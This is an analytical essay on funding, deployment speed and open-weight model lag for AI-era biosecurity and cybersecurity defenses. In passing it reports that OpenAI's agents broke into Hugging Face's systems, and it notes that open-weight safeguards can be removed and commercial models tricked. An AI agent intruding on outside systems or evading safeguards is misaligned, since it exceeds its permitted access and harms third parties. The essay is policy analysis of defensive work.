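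The people who most need protection may be unable to pay for it. Moulange writes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that the drug company GSK spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine based on the same technology. Tuberculosis mostly kills people in poorer countries, while many people in rich countries will pay to avoid shingles.

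Companies pay for protection when they keep the benefit. Zaremba notes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that many large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems, and that AI companies put substantial resources into the safety of their own models. This spending doesn't cover shared software, small utilities, defenses against diseases that may never spread, or outside checks on AI companies.

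It also leaves out tools for verifying how a data center uses its chips, which governments would need if they ever agreed to limit some kinds of AI development. According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on these tools by some optimistic counts. IFP considers the tools too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone.

### Pledges and grants in 2026

Zaremba runs the AI resilience program at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation has pledged $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases, the largest pledge in this area, but has not said over how many years. In the spring of 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That money also has to cover jobs and community programs. Even if $1 billion a year went entirely to AI resilience and curing diseases,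 the pledge would take 25 years to pay out.

By mid-2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of the pledge. Zaremba's priorities for the program are biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI safety and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation may not have published the list of grants by late September, when its home page still linked to his announcement as the program's latest news.

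Its other programs have named amounts and, in most cases, recipients. In April it announced $100 million for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for shared scientific datasets. In October the foundation promised $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). These three commitments total more than $275 million, a little over a quarter of the promised billion. The foundation has other programs, so its total commitments are probably higher, but funders often pay large grants over several years, so it could have spent less.

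Coefficient Giving has a longer record. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. It expects its biosecurity grants to exceed $100 million this year. If technical AI safety grants stay near their 2025 level, the two programs will make up about 13% of the $2 billion.

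Coefficient is short of people as well as money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that grantmakers' time is scarce and that a good theoretical paper on using AI labor for safety is far from an actual plan for funding it. The biosecurity team has found that people with exciting proposals often wait too long to ask for money, so this year it let them start with a form of at most 500 words. An AI agent could fill in such a form in a minute, but then grantmakers, like open-source software maintainers, would have more to read.

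Some of the funding that governments announce comes from companies. In October the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab worth up to £300 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that only £100 million of this is public money. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute the rest as model credits, computing, access and technical support. The lab is supposed to find new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but the government's announcement named no director, site, start date or spending period.

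Earlier that month the chip maker Nvidia had pledged $250 million of computing power for AI safety research in the UK. OpenAI's billion-dollar Daybreak program offers subsidized access, training and support. Most of this aid pays for the kind of labor that has already become cheap. It suits alignment research, where AI agents and GPUs can do much of the work, but computing credits can't pay for a vaccine trial. The US government could pay for trials, but it has cut its support for mRNA vaccines.

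Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar figure by estimating the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assuming a 10% annual payout. The projection depended on both companies listing their shares. Anthropic did so in November, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026).

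Relying on money from AI shares would make the budget for scrutinizing AI companies depend on those companies' share prices. Coefficient, whose money comes mostly from Facebook shares, gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. If future grants come from AI shares instead, a crash could leave less money for such investigations.

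### From a released tool to a working defense

A funder can also pay for a tool that no defender uses. Moulange, who writes about biological and chemical defense, complained in 2025 that researchers often promise to transform pandemic preparedness, publish their code and stop there. In his view, a released tool becomes a defense only once defenders want it, have access to it, can fit it into their work, and do measurably better with it than with what they had before.

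Each condition can fail separately. The developers may never have asked vaccine makers what they need. The instructions may be so poor that installing the software takes a month. Moulange knew academics who went without reasoning models for months because they didn't have the expensive subscriptions, and he describes government computer systems as slow and hard to change.

Losses at each stage of adoption compound. Suppose 60% of a country's outbreak laboratories want a tool, half of those can get access, and half of those with access can fit it into their work. Only 15% of laboratories then use it. If it makes them twice as fast and all the laboratories are the same size, the country's total output rises by 15%, even though the developer can accurately say that the tool doubles the speed of laboratories that use it.

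Moulange wants developers to confirm demand before they build anything, and to give defenders early prototypes so both can learn. He also thinks defenders should get new models before the public does. OpenAI has since taken a step in this direction by offering biodefense access to GPT-Rosalind, but vaccine makers still have to find the model useful and fit it into their work.

Moulange also warns against tools that help attackers and defenders equally. Citing work by RAND, he argues that biology already favors the attacker, who can choose one of more than 1,500 known pathogens and needs only a small amount, which then spreads by itself. Defenders have to prepare for all of them and make enough vaccine for billions of people. Their main advantages are money, facilities and the freedom to work openly. If software speeds up the design of vaccines and pathogens by the same factor, defenders still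 have to manufacture the vaccine. He would therefore prioritize tools with little use in an attack, such as software that traces an engineered microbe to the laboratory that made it.

He calls for randomized controlled trials among expert defenders to find out whether a tool helps them. Researchers could give a new tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of outbreak analysts, let the rest work as before, and compare how quickly and accurately the two groups identify planted threats.

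OpenAI, SecureBio and CEPI don't appear to have published such a trial of their defensive tools. METR's randomized comparison of two Claude models had the right design but didn't test defensive work. SecureBio estimated that AI models cut its experts' review work by 80%, but it had no comparison group. CEPI and PATH are planning a controlled pilot of software for writing trial protocols, and that pilot might meet Moulange's standard. Until somebody runs such trials, funders can't tell whether a tool has sped up a defense or only one task within it.

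### How long before open-weight models catch up

A developer that limits how its closed model is used can give defenders a new ability before most attackers have it. That advantage mostly disappears once an open-weight model is equally capable, since users can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to build defenses as the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

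On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high as Kimi on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 was that model. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

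Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimates six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October newsletter). IFP uses about eight months, based on past Chinese and open-weight models. Defenders should probably plan around the cybersecurity figure, because a model can score well overall and still be mediocre at hacking.

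All of these numbers are uncertain. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so defenders with access to a restricted model could have more time than he calculates. Defenders could also have less time, because attackers who have their own strong models, or can trick a commercial one, don't need to wait.

Open-weight models can already attack software whose users are slow to update. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model analyzed patches that had not yet reached Firefox users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

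### Starting early enough

Suppose a defense takes F months to fund, R months to research and D months to deploy, and agents do the research s times faster. Work begins H months before a closed model first has the dangerous ability, and open-weight models get it L months after that. Then

months of exposure = F + R/s + D − H − L

A negative result means that the defense is ready first. In a hypothetical case, funding takes 6 months, research takes 12 and deployment takes 9. Agents that do the research ten times faster would cut the research stage to 1.2 months.

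| How defenders prepare | Exposure with a 3-month lag | Exposure with a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Start when the closed model appears, without agents | 24 months | 20.5 months |
| Start when it appears, with agents | 13.2 months | 9.7 months |
| Start a year earlier, without agents | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Start a year earlier, with agents | 1.2 months | none, ready 2.3 months before |
| Start a year earlier, with agents and funding arranged in 1 month | none, ready 3.8 months before | none, ready 7.3 months before |

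In this example, starting a year earlier helps slightly more than using the agents, and neither is enough alone. Once the agents are ten times faster, making them a hundred times faster would save only about another month, while arranging the funding in one month instead of six would save five months.

The table overstates the benefit of starting early, because agents available a year earlier would be less capable. If they made the research only three times faster, it would take four months instead of 1.2, and the defense in the fourth row would be half a month late even with the longer lag. Defenders can instead use the year to secure money, sign contracts and prepare users, and leave the research until the new model arrives. If that preparation cut deployment from nine months to three, the defense would be ready 4.2 months after the closed model appeared, within the 6.5-month lag.

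A defensive program may not finish in time. IFP proposes Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort in which leading models would find and patch flaws in open-source code. IFP expected Chinese organizations to have a widely usable model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, about eight months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. If Patchlight had begun the day Mythos Preview was introduced and progressed steadily, it would have been 22% complete by the end of 2026. If it had begun a year earlier, it would have been 56% complete.

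Patching the most dangerous flaws first could remove much more than 22% of the risk. But attackers would keep improving. IFP says AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate, they would double seven times during a three-year program.

### Can emergencies or agents speed up adoption?

People disagree about whether AI will speed up deployment as well as research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks. The summer's attacks on water utilities fit their argument, because many utilities had not applied a free fix despite months of warnings.

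Institutions can move faster in an emergency. In October 2026, so many critical software flaws came to light, including the PHP ones, that some people called the month "Black October." In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the crisis brought more people and resources into patching. He even sees a *Wall Street Journal* report of strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The COVID-19 vaccines are a stronger example because governments paid for factories and trials on a scale they had not considered before the pandemic.

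But the strain on responders also supports Kapoor and colleagues' view. In an emergency, skilled people can move from one job to another within days, but training new ones takes much longer. The emergency also begins when the damage does, which is too late to start deploying a defense that takes nine months.

Agents might speed up adoption even without an emergency. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. A scientist can often start using a chatbot without buying equipment or changing lab procedures. Agents could also write the missing instructions and fix the slow installations that Moulange complains about. But they can't take responsibility for a hospital's decision to change its equipment, or make a town's only water operator trust a stranger.

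Kapoor and colleagues are therefore probably right that utilities, hospitals and regulators will adopt new tools slowly. Individual researchers and software companies can adopt them much faster, as OpenAI did when it had agents patch its own systems. To test how far Black October changed the slower institutions, researchers could compare how long these institutions took to install critical patches before October with how long they take in the spring of 2027. If the improvement disappears once news coverage fades, the crisis will have increased their effort only temporarily.

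### What defenders can arrange in advance

The simplest way to prepare is to reserve computing power. Forethought has urged AI companies and governments to set some aside for defensive work, and IFP wants people who defend critical infrastructure to get it free. The owner can sell or use the capacity until defenders need it, so reserving it need not cost much. Reserved capacity would help most with work that needs many GPUs, like Chen's week-long alignment runs. The owner would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency, because a company racing its rivals will want the same chips at the same time.

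Advance purchase commitments address the lack of customers. A government promises to buy a certain amount of a product at a set price if somebody develops it and it meets agreed standards. Suppose a company could develop an antiviral for $400 million and would earn $3 billion from it in a pandemic, but the chance of a pandemic while the patent lasts is 10%. Its expected income is $300 million, so it doesn't develop the drug. If the government promises to buy $200 million worth for its stockpile, the expected income rises to $500 million and the drug is worth developing. If agents had instead cut the research cost by $50 million, the company still wouldn't have developed it.

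The example leaves out the chance that the drug fails. Accounting for that risk would require a larger promise, although the government would pay nothing if the drug failed. IFP recommends that BARDA make such commitments for antivirals that work against many viruses. Companies would have to believe that BARDA will still want the drugs years later, and its cuts to mRNA projects may make that harder to believe.

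Building datasets and tests in advance may be the best use of cheap research labor, because every later model can use them. Mahajan and Trefethen observe that AI has recently made discoveries in parts of mathematics, where researchers can verify a result without collecting new data. They expect many advances in medicine to need more observations, and warn that valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason or capacity to pay for them.

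An OpenAI Foundation grant supports OpenADMET, which will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. It will also run competitions in which entrants predict results they haven't seen. Laboratories have to make the measurements first, so this preparation can't wait for an emergency. Some biological data would also help an attacker, and IFP wants the US government to test access controls for the small part of pathogen data that is easiest to misuse.

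Prizes could save grantmakers some time because the funder describes the problem and pays whoever solves it, without having to choose a team in advance. IFP suggests them for problems in verifying how AI chips are used, where the goal is clear. If an automatic check can judge the entries, thousands of agents could compete without giving reviewers much more to read. Small teams would still need equipment. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so IFP also proposes shared hardware where teams can build prototypes and attack one another's.

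These ideas are part of a larger IFP plan with 23 recommendations. IFP wrote it in response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to set risk thresholds in advance. If automated AI research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research, defenses or wider use of existing AI.

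The plan's main strength is that much of it would be worth doing even if AI research never becomes fully automated. Stockpiled respirators would help in a natural pandemic, and patched software protects against ordinary criminals. IFP also notes that defenses against biological attack depend more on factories and infrastructure than on knowledge, so it asks for stockpiles, always-ready manufacturing capacity, and large trials of far-ultraviolet light and other ways to clean air.

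Moving AI researchers to defensive work is a less convincing remedy for physical bottlenecks. These researchers could quickly contribute to alignment or software security, but they wouldn't speed up the delivery of electrical transformers. The thresholds also don't exist yet, and IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year.

Another part of the plan is to lengthen the lag through tighter controls on exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. In the exposure formula, an extra month of lag reduces exposure as much as getting funding a month sooner. But the lag depends on how foreign companies and governments respond, and a longer lag would also keep better open-weight models from the utilities and volunteers who could use them for defense.

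American institutions can speed up funding on their own, but so far they have been slow. A year after proposing the Great Refactor, IFP still describes it as something somebody could set up.
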